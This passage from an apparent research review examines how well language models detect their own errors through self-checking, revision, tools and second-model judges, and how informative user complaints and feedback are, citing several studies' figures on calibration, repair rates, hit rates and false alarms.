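Self-checking has another problem, which doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models with published weights a multiple-choice question and a proposed answer, then asked how confident they were in that answer. The same answer appeared in one version as the model's own earlier reply and in the other as part of the user's message. The researchers tested all four options this way, so many of the replies attributed to the model were answers it would not have chosen.

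Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared to come from the user. The average gap was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2's gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points, respectively. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between about 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from the user.

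Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the model's confidence rises because having given an answer counts as a reason to trust it, since a model with a better answer would have given that one instead. As a check, this is circular because it uses the answer as evidence for itself.

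As a simple remedy, they propose moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. On average, this lowered the expected calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. Three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have produced some of this improvement. But the remedy also lowered the error by an average of 0.06 to 0.18 on maths problems and questions without listed options.

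Moving the answer probably has little effect on learned errors. Confidence shifted similarly for right and wrong answers, so the move improves calibration more than it improves the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model has learned a false baking temperature, it will use that temperature in the check no matter who seems to have given the answer.

### Why models guess

Training can also produce errors when none of the text is false. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging whether statements are valid. Suppose half the statements in a test are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can serve as the judge if it accepts every statement whose probability is above a set threshold. Its rate of writing errors then satisfies

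error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of possible errors. For a person's birthday, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. If a model misjudges 10% of such birthday claims, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

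Rare facts such as birthdays are hard for a model because they follow no pattern. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess whether a claimed date is right. It misclassifies about half of such claims, and nearly every date it writes is wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a lower bound on such errors under idealised conditions. The newer proof also covers models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know".

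These errors aren't inevitable, because a model could say "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead because of the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76, so it ranks higher on the leaderboard. If the benchmark subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 52 and the cautious model would still score 70. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks they already rely on. They argue that adding a few separate tests for false statements would not be enough while most other tests still rewarded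 guessing.

This explanation supports a narrower criticism of self-assessment than the sceptics' main argument does. When a model hasn't learned a fact, there is often a usable sign that it is guessing, but its training rewards it for answering anyway. Penalising wrong answers should help with these errors. It would help much less with falsehoods the model has learned, because a model has little reason to withhold an answer to which it assigns a 95% chance of being right.

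### Revising without new information

If a model could reliably find its own mistakes, asking it to review an answer should improve the answer. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that models tended to do worse after trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) cites other work that attributes the difficulty to finding mistakes rather than fixing them, since models can correct errors when shown where they are.

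Reviewing also puts right answers at risk. If a model starts with accuracy a, and the review repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then reviews its answers, correcting 20% of the wrong ones and making 10% of the right ones wrong. It gains 6 right answers and loses 7. A model that starts out more accurate has to be more selective about which answers it changes.

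Some apparent corrections only fix an answer's format. A grading program usually looks for the final answer in a set form and marks the response wrong if it can't find one. A model may work out the right answer but run out of space before stating it. If the review then adds the missing line, the score rises even though the reasoning was already right.

A model's score can rise after it reviews its work because it changes its answer or because the scoring program can now read the answer. Chen and colleagues separated these effects in 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights and Gemma 4 with 12 billion. The largest gain was 14.5 percentage points, for the 9-billion-weight Qwen model on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Only 0.8 of those points came from questions where the program could read an answer both before and after the review.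 In another test, they kept the reasoning from both rounds and forced the model to end each with a readable answer. The gain shrank to 5.3 points, so format explains most of the original gain but perhaps not all.

The same problem can make a review look harmful. Reviewing seemed to lower the 2-billion-weight Qwen model's score on school maths problems by 21.3 points when the prompts often caused the model to run out of space, but by 1.7 points with better prompts. Earlier results on self-correction, favourable or not, are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers checked how often the grading program failed to find an answer.

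With the effects of formatting excluded, the models with 4 to 12 billion weights left most of their answers unchanged, though reviewing brought a small but real improvement on short trivia questions. The smallest models changed more of their answers, and in five of six comparisons the changes did more harm than good. Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, including one with 550 billion weights, and found no net effect from changed answers, despite apparent gains of up to 27.5 points. That test is weak evidence because many of the first answers were unreadable and the provider withdrew one of the models partway through.

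A short request to review an answer is also a limited form of self-correction, and the main experiments ran with extended reasoning switched off. Calderon and colleagues found that extended reasoning can recover facts a model has stored but can't state directly, and reviewing may have produced the small gain on trivia in a similar way. Reviewing can't retrieve a fact the model never learned, and the implanted-fact experiments suggest that it rarely corrects a plausible falsehood the model has learned.

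### Search, code and second models

A model in use can check its answers with tools instead of relying on its weights. A web search would have corrected the outdated answer about Pennsylvania's governor, and a line of code would have counted the single D in DEEPSEEK. These are good reasons to give models tools, but they are consistent with the sceptics' argument, because each tool adds evidence that the weights did not supply.

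Tools don't catch everything, though. A search may return the same mistake the model learned, since much of its training text came from the web. Running a program tests whether the code works, not whether the facts written into it are true. Slocum and colleagues included tasks such as writing software for a smart oven, and found that the trained models generally used their implanted facts in this kind of work. A program that bakes cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F will still run without errors. And if a model searches only when its confidence is low, it will tend to skip the search for the errors it states most confidently.

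A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B gave self-consistent errors. This result probably overstates how much a second model helps in general, since the Llama model is much larger and should make fewer errors anyway, and models trained on the same web pages can share a misconception.

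To use this difference, the researchers had a second model read each answer and trained another probe on its activations. Combining the two probes raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 on familiar question sets, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on new ones. A smaller second model could also help. For Qwen2.5 7B's errors on science questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion weights raised the score to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion instead raised it to 0.879.

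Even when a second model finds an error, it may not get the first model to correct it. Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with the trained models for four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from the false facts. The trained models mostly kept to what they had learned, except on some of the most implausible facts, and they often argued back with supporting details from the synthetic documents. A second model is therefore more useful if it can block or replace an answer than if it can only argue with the first model.

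## The case that user complaints supply information the model lacks

Checking answers with a second model helps little when both models learned the same mistake. Users can draw on sources outside the training text, which is the main argument for paying attention to their complaints. When a model repeats a falsehood in every sample, its own checks will usually miss it, but a user who knows better can still object.

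### What a user can know

Users know their own circumstances. If someone asks how to reset a boiler, the model may describe a common type, and only the user can see that theirs is different. Users also know about recent events. A resident of Pennsylvania knows who governs the state now, even if the model's training text from 2022 names someone else. Some users are experts, such as a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose. Users can also test an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs a model's code and reports an error. A model with tools could run the code itself or look up the governor, but it can't see the user's boiler.

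A complaint that an answer didn't fit the user's circumstances doesn't necessarily mean the answer was inaccurate. The instructions may have been right for most boilers, and the complaint adds a fact missing from the question. Users' expertise is also less independent of the training text than it may seem, because people read the web too. A user who believes a popular misconception won't object when the model repeats it.

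### From a 2019 chatbot to natural feedback

Researchers studied users' reactions before large language models became common. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a chatbot for small talk that collected its own training examples. One network chose each reply from a list, and another estimated from the user's next message how satisfied the user was. When the estimate was low, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead.

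The researchers trained the chatbot on these answers and on messages from users who seemed satisfied. In a test of picking the right reply from 20 options, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% if it had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7% to 46.3% if it had started with 131,000. Training it on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers kept only the replies that seemed to satisfy the user.

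They also compared two ways of detecting a bad reply, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged replies that were bad, and recall is the share of bad replies that the method flagged. On a score that combines the two, a classifier that read the user's next message reached 0.84 after training on 1,000 examples. The chatbot's own uncertainty scored at most 0.56, while flagging every reply would have scored about 0.55. Small talk is an unfavourable test for uncertainty, because many replies may be equally acceptable. The classifier was also predicting users' satisfaction, which isn't the same as accuracy, but the user's next message still contained information about bad replies that the chatbot's confidence did not.

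Chatbot users often react to answers without being asked. The 101 reactions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues marked in 2024 fall into five categories, from repeated requests to praise, and differ in how much information they give the model. "No, I meant Tuesday" includes the correction, "you're wrong" identifies an error without correcting it, and "are you sure?" may express only doubt.

These reactions came from 77 of 223 conversations, or about 35%. All the conversations had at least two turns, so the sample leaves out users who got a bad answer and left without replying. A second annotator re-marked part of the sample, and agreement on whether a passage was feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

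Feedback seems to have become more common. The sample contained about 41 reactions per 100 conversations, excluding praise. Earlier annotators had found only 11 such reactions in 100 conversations with the 2019 chatbot, though they also found 48 errors, so users had reasons to complain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally.

The count depends heavily on how researchers define feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked every user message after the first for feedback in 34 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. They found it in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their count probably differs from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' because the two teams distinguished complaints from follow-up requests differently. The difference in data probably doesn't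 explain the gap, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic method found feedback about equally often in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection they had sampled.

Liu, Zhang and Choi also checked whether users were mainly complaining about refusals to answer. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies they examined and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere, so most complaints seem to be about the content of an answer.

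Automatic methods can collect feedback on a large scale, but they make many mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model their five definitions and asked it to find matching passages. It found 134 in the hand-marked sample, and 58 of these matched the 101 that the annotator had marked, though many of the others were debatable. The method produced nearly 174,000 examples of feedback from about 334,000 conversations.

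Some researchers look for signals outside the conversation. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid participants as they read answers. Adding these signals raised accuracy from 55% to 64% in predicting which answers the participants preferred. Such data may show what a reader liked or found hard to follow, but they are weak evidence about whether an answer was true.

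### Repairing planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether complaints help a model repair its answers. They started with 500 difficult requests, including software, maths and logic problems, and took answers from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which they assumed were right. Gemini 3 Flash then planted an error in each answer while changing as little else as possible. It made four flawed versions of every answer, one for each type of error:

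- It swapped a cause and its effect, so that a rise in interest rates caused high inflation instead of the reverse.
- It left out a crucial detail, so that a command to delete inactive accounts deleted every account.
- It replaced a key name with a related one, such as one Python library with another.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was not an administrator.

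Gemini also wrote three complaints about each error, in the short, careless style of someone typing on a phone. The strongest complaint gave the correction. A weaker one described the problem without correcting it, and the weakest just called the answer wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the flawed answers with and without a complaint. Without a complaint, the model received only a general instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each revision against the full correction. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.81). The table shows the share of planted errors that each model repaired.

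| Complaint | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong", with no details | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Full correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

These figures are for the 500 difficult requests. For the smaller model, the paper's main text instead gives 42.7% without a complaint and 77.9% with a full correction, while its tables give 40.4% and 76.7% when creative-writing tasks are included. The difficult requests are the better test because human annotators confirmed that the planted change made the answer wrong in 92% of a sample of difficult requests, but in only 59% of a sample of creative-writing tasks.

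A full correction contains the answer, so the bottom row mostly measures whether the model can follow the user's instructions. The two weaker complaints are better evidence of whether users can help the model find errors. The larger model missed 13.7% of the errors on its own. A bare "wrong" reduced that by about a quarter, and a description of the problem by about half. For the smaller model, the reductions were about a fifth and a third.

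The gain from a bare complaint is uncertain for the larger model. The researchers tested the weaker complaints on only about 400 answers, where a gain of about 3 percentage points could easily be chance. On errors that swapped cause and effect, the larger model did worse when told it was wrong, repairing 79.6% of them instead of 84.8%.

All the complaints about planted errors were true, so a model could do well by accepting every one. The experiment doesn't test whether models yield to false complaints. It also leaves out the errors that are hardest for a model to find in its own answers. Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors and was also the larger of the two revising models, so it could recognise most of them. A falsehood that Gemini had learned in training would appear in the test only by accident.

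### Complaints from real conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the 2026 experiment with complaints from ShareLM, a collection of real chats with various models. Many of these complaints expressed a personal preference, as when a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. The researchers therefore had Gemini 3 Flash select complaints about problems that any user with the same question would want fixed. It accepted only 47.9% of the complaints. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them.

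A single message can contain both a correction and a preference. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and compare each part with the original request. They call a part a Fix if every fully valid answer to the request must meet the user's demand, as with a factual correction. A part is a Spec if only some valid answers meet the demand, as with a wish for a kitchen analogy. It is a Null if it is unclear, conflicts with the request or is unrelated to it, as when the user also asks for a poem. Filtering whole messages can discard a correction because it arrived with a preference, or keep the preference because of the correction.

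On 1,000 complaints that passed the filter, seeing the complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These gains are at least as relevant as those on planted errors, because real users wrote the complaints about answers they had received. But an issue counted as resolved if Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that the new answer addressed the complaint, and nobody had established that the complaint was right. A revision that adopted a user's mistake could therefore count as a success, and a model that had not seen the complaint could fail by leaving a correct answer unchanged.

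Even Gemini's verdicts on whether a revision addressed the complaint are doubtful. On 63 real examples, they agreed with human annotators' verdicts with a kappa of only 0.24. Some complaints, such as "that's incorrect", are also too vague to check a revision against. The results are good evidence that models use what users write, but weak evidence of how much more accurate this makes their answers.

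### Why an automatic judge misses corrections

Researchers often compare two answers by asking a language model which is better. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this, complaints seemed to make the revisions worse. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the conversation and two revisions, one written with the complaint and one without, but not the complaint itself. For the larger model's revisions of planted errors, it preferred the one written without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the one written with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. In real conversations, the gap was wider, at 55.4% to 32.5%.

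This preference isn't always a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the error and the one written without the complaint may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore selected the cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the error. The table shows how often the judge chose that revision.

| Revisions by | Planted errors | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
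| Larger model | 54.6% of 205 | 34.0% of 215 |
| Smaller model | 80.8% of 574 | 54.0% of 274 |

The results for real conversations depend on the same doubtful verdicts about which revisions resolved the issue, so the judge may sometimes have been right. The planted errors are firmer evidence that an automatic judge can miss a genuine correction.

One explanation is that models fail as judges on the same errors that they fail to repair. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision written with the complaint had repaired the planted error, so the correct choice was known. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors that it could repair on its own, compared with 72.2% on errors that it could repair only with a complaint.

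The two failures are therefore related, but the overlap is far from complete, since a random choice between the two versions would be right half the time. Some errors may also be subtle enough to be hard for any model, whatever it has learned. A stronger judge did better on the errors that Qwen3-8B could repair only with a complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct version in 80.8% of these cases, compared with 67.6% for Qwen itself. In a smaller test with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 95.2% of such cases.

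Adding more judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one automatic judge made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. Three language models repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. On the 12 errors where the first judge was most confident, they repeated it in 32 of 36 verdicts. A few of the shared "errors" could be mistakes in the human labels, which would also lead the judges to agree with each other.

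A second explanation is that the judge rewards style. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model classify the larger model's revisions, those written with a complaint contained more corrections of facts and logic, while those written without one more often improved tone or formatting. They then had some answers revised twice. The judge preferred answers with two general revisions to answers with one general revision and one that used the complaint, by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version that used the complaint resolved the issue, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time.

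Another of their results suggests that such distractions cause more of the judge's failures than missing knowledge does. When they showed the judge an original answer and a copy that differed in little except the planted error, it chose the original 97–99% of the time. Even if all its failures in that test had been among the 205 difficult cases in the table, it would have recognised the error in more than three quarters of those cases. But it chose correctly in only 54.6% of them when it had two full revisions to compare.

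Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that complaints may carry information missing from the model's weights. For most of the planted errors, it seems more likely that the complaint helped the model locate the mistake. That is still useful, because models can often fix mistakes they would not have found on their own. It is more plausible that complaints supply missing information when they concern a user's circumstances or recent events, but the experiment didn't analyse those complaints separately.

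### Using a complaint or starting again

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether a second attempt at an answer is better when the model is given the user's complaint, and found little benefit. From each of two chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, they took 1,000 exchanges in which an automatic classifier had found negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the original chats, then wrote two new answers for each exchange, one using only the user's original request and the other also using the first answer and the user's feedback.

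A reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, was used to compare the two answers. When its input did not include the feedback, it gave the answer written with feedback the higher score in 19% of cases for LMSYS and 9% for WildChat. When its input included the feedback, the figures rose to 48% and 44%, still below half.

Liu, Zhang and Choi also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, each time on about 20,000 new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on answers written with feedback did better than models trained on fresh answers in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they did worse in all four. For Mistral trained on WildChat, the WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught models to guess at unstated wishes,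 which makes their answers worse when a request is already clear.

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had reported better results from training. They trained Mistral-7B on answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original in 78% of comparisons. Training on the same number of random chats instead gave 75%, so most of the improvement probably came from learning the chat format. Adding answers that users had criticised, as examples to avoid, raised the figure only from 78% to 79%.

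Some of the noise in Liu, Zhang and Choi's data came from the classifier rather than users. In their hand-marked conversations, the classifier's negative-feedback labels matched the annotators' labels only about 30% of the time. Many of the "complaints" in the experiment may therefore have been ordinary follow-up requests.

In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the evaluation was biased against feedback. This is a good explanation for the results of 19% and 9%. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, a judge that sees only the first request has no reason to prefer the vegan recipe. The bias doesn't explain the 48% and 44%, because the reward model could see the feedback in those comparisons. That reward model was an older and weaker judge than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and may have rewarded style even when it could see the complaint, but the 2026 experiments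 don't test this.

The two teams also compared complaints against different baselines. In the 2026 experiments, the model without a complaint had to revise a flawed answer, so it could easily carry the flaw over. In the 2025 experiments, it started again from the user's request. A fresh answer from Gemini 3 Flash would probably not contain most of the planted errors, because Gemini had inserted them deliberately. The repair rates therefore don't show whether a complaint is more useful than asking the model to start again. Starting again should help much less with a falsehood the model learned in training, because the new answer comes from the same weights.

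Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but they tested only revision. Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on users' follow-up messages, without asking a judge to choose between rewritten answers. For each token of the original answer, they compare the probability that the model gives it with and without the user's next message in the prompt:

A = log [p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation)]

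Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. If the next message makes the token less likely, A is negative and training reduces the token's probability in similar conversations. If a user asks for a yes or no and then objects to a full sentence, the method penalises the extra words but not the "yes".

They applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations and tested four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, scores rose by between 0.9 and 8.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning using questions with fixed correct answers, changes ranged from a 0.1-point loss to a 0.8-point gain. The training seems to have taught the models more about what users want from an answer than about which answers are true.

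## The case that complaints are too few and too often wrong

Don-Yehiya and colleagues supplied a true complaint with each error in their planted-error tests. Ordinary users complain about only some of the errors they meet, and they sometimes complain about right answers. Sceptics argue that the share of wrong answers that draw a complaint (the hit rate) is too low, and the share of right answers that draw one (the false alarm rate) too high, for complaints to make up for the errors that self-checks miss.

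An error leads to a useful complaint only if the user doubts the answer, checks it, reaches the right verdict and reports it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin point out in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (2026) that research often confuses doubting an answer with checking it or deciding not to use it. A user can doubt an answer and still act on it without telling anyone.

### From an error to a complaint

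In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 180 people through most of these steps. Each participant worked on three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with a list of requirements beside the chat. One of the assistant's three answers met every requirement. The other two each broke one, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the participant needed it within a week. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant about their preferences. Everyone then marked any paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant.

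Participants named the broken requirement in 38% of the faulty answers when the assistant had not asked clarifying questions and 30% when it had, a difference that could be due to chance. At the end, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked whether the participant had noticed it. Participants said they had noticed 50% of the mistakes without clarifying questions and 40% with them. These figures may be too high, because a mistake can seem obvious once someone has explained it.

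Across both groups, participants reported noticing 162 of the 360 planted mistakes, and they had named 72% of those. They recalled suspecting a problem without identifying it for another 84, but had named the mistake in only 1% of these cases and left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 90%. Participants had not noticed most of the mistakes they failed to name, and a vague suspicion hardly ever led to a useful complaint.

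The clarifying questions seem to have drawn attention away from some mistakes. Participants named 37% of the mistakes in parts of the decision the assistant hadn't asked about, but only 23% of those in parts it had asked about. Someone was apparently less likely to object to the late delivery if they had just said they would install the lock themselves and then read an answer that respected this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled.

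The experiment made checking easier than usual. The answers were only about 200 words long, the requirements stayed on the screen, and participants had instructions to compare the two. But none of the participants would be using the lock, and people spending their own money might read more carefully.

Factual errors are probably harder to catch, since the user has to look beyond the list of requirements. In a pilot, 21 people each saw one answer that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its supporting source. Six found the broken requirement, and one found the factual error. Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people detected them. A sample of 21 is too small to give a precise rate, but the result suggests the 38% is too optimistic for factual errors.

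### Who doubts and who checks

People can recognise false statements when asked to. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, a neuroimaging study from 2026, 27 participants each judged 120 items and got 84% of them right. But in everyday use, people are usually trying to get something done, and nothing prompts them to look for errors.

Users do say they want accurate answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave, and 49% asked for truthfulness, more than for any other trait. The researchers also fact-checked 50 conversations from the same dataset, PRISM, in which people chose between answers from older models. Twelve conversations contained factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. Users did not always notice the errors, and two chose the answer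 with the most mistakes, though an expert in Italian comics did catch one error. The sample is too small and the models too old to estimate how often current models are wrong, but it shows that people can prefer an answer without noticing its errors.

In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), participants were more satisfied with answers they considered factually correct. But in the experiment on factual quality, their ratings didn't differ significantly between sound and flawed answers. Participants did better in a second experiment, which concerned the viewpoints in an answer.

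Easy access to a web search doesn't solve the problem. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the sites they opened.

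Whether people checked the chatbot's answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and those who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so searching may help more with simpler facts.

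When the chatbot was wrong, people whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 31% lower odds of choosing the right answer. The same difference in knowledge of chatbots and AI went with about 50% higher odds. Familiarity with the topic went with 36% lower odds. This is surprising, because most of the 25 people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) could judge ChatGPT's accuracy on subjects they knew. A likely explanation is that participants in the experiment rated how familiar a topic felt, and a topic can feel familiar to someone who can't answer a tricky question about it.

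Encouraging users to be more suspicious in general would probably raise the false alarm rate along with the hit rate. Participants who rated a question as hard for the chatbot were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but much less likely when it was right. They gave the rating after answering, so it may partly reflect a choice they had already made.

### Buttons and written reactions

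Many users who notice an error don't report it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If a tenth of the answers had been wrong, and every rating had been a thumbs-down on a wrong answer, the developers would still have reported only about 6% of the errors. Nam and colleagues think people have little reason to interrupt their work to press a button.

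The rate was somewhat higher on a public website where an AI system reviews research papers. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users voted on 2.5% of the system's 27,587 comments on their papers, and voted against 1.0%.

Some users don't see the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a way to report errors. In usability tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the buttons for an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious or technical, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote. The rate of thumbs-down may therefore understate the problems users consider most important.

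Button ratings also tend to be favourable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of ratings of Claude were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, though the people who rate answers may not be typical users. Written reactions are more often negative than positive. In the Google data, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found that praise was rare in public chat collections, while later messages often contained negative feedback. But tone is a poor guide to accuracy. As Nam and colleagues note, a user may be frustrated by a right answer that they don't understand, or happy with one that is subtly wrong.

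The channel people use to give feedback can affect how many corrections a developer sees. *SEAM* (2026) describes a small trial of a system that stored a community's posts and connected them with earlier ones. Twelve people left 27 ratings, 23 of them positive. In the same trial, 21 people wrote 155 follow-up messages, and about a quarter of these corrected the system or added to a post. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed nearly all of the corrections.

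### Complaints about right answers

Nobody seems to have measured the false alarm rate for factual answers in everyday use. Measuring it would require checking a large random sample of answers, including those that drew no complaint. A few studies give some indication of the rate.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines WildChat replies in which the assistant clearly disagreed with or endorsed a user's claim. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct, and whether the user's next message pushed back by disputing the reply or insisting on the original claim. The table shows how often users pushed back when they replied.

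| Assistant's reply | Assistant judged wrong | Assistant judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 23.8% | 19.3% |
| Endorsed the user's claim | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Users pushed back a little more often when the assistant was wrong, but whether the assistant had disagreed with them mattered more. The contrast between wrong and right replies was clearer in a sample of disagreements that a second model re-judged, where users pushed back on 26.6% of wrong replies and 13.8% of right ones. These rates shouldn't be applied directly to ordinary factual answers, because Huang selected replies that took an explicit position, the analysis was exploratory, and some of the "wrong" replies were unjustified refusals or objections rather than false statements.

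Complaints from simulated users were much more informative than those from real users. A GPT-based simulator pushed back against 48.8% of the wrong disagreements and 21.1% of the right ones. Experiments that use a language model to play the user may therefore make complaints look more informative than they are.

On the paper-review website, a language model sorted the 283 comments that users had voted against by the likely reason for the vote. It classed 38.5% as raising a problem that didn't exist and 22.3% as correct points that the user had dismissed. Most of the others were trivial or asked for unreasonable detail. If the users were mostly the papers' authors, they had a motive to reject valid criticism, so people may be fairer to answers on other subjects. But even a justified complaint may be about a preference rather than accuracy, which is why Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only 47.9%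 of their real complaints.

Zheng and colleagues found far fewer false alarms, but they used a stricter definition, counting only claims that an answer broke a requirement when it didn't. Participants made such claims in about 1% of all cases. The researchers give no separate figure for correct answers, but their rounded percentages imply at most 3 of the 90 correct answers in each group, or about 3%. Participants also asked for some change to 39% of the correct answers, or 24% after clarifying questions, mostly to suit their preferences or to get more information. The false alarm rate would be much higher if these requests counted as complaints.

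### How likely a complaint is to be right

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that someone complained about it, is

P(wrong | complaint) = e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and draw a complaint. The denominator adds the share that are right and draw one. The table applies the formula to 10,000 answers, assuming for illustration that h is 30% and f is 2%.

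| | 10% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about wrong answers | 300 | 60 |
| Complaints about right answers | 180 | 196 |
| Chance that an answer with a complaint is wrong | 62.5% | 23% |
| Chance that an answer without a complaint is wrong | 7.4% | 1.4% |

Users behave the same way in both columns. Complaints are less reliable in the second because it has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that users can mistakenly complain about. At these complaint rates, most complaints are wrong once the error rate falls below 6.25%.

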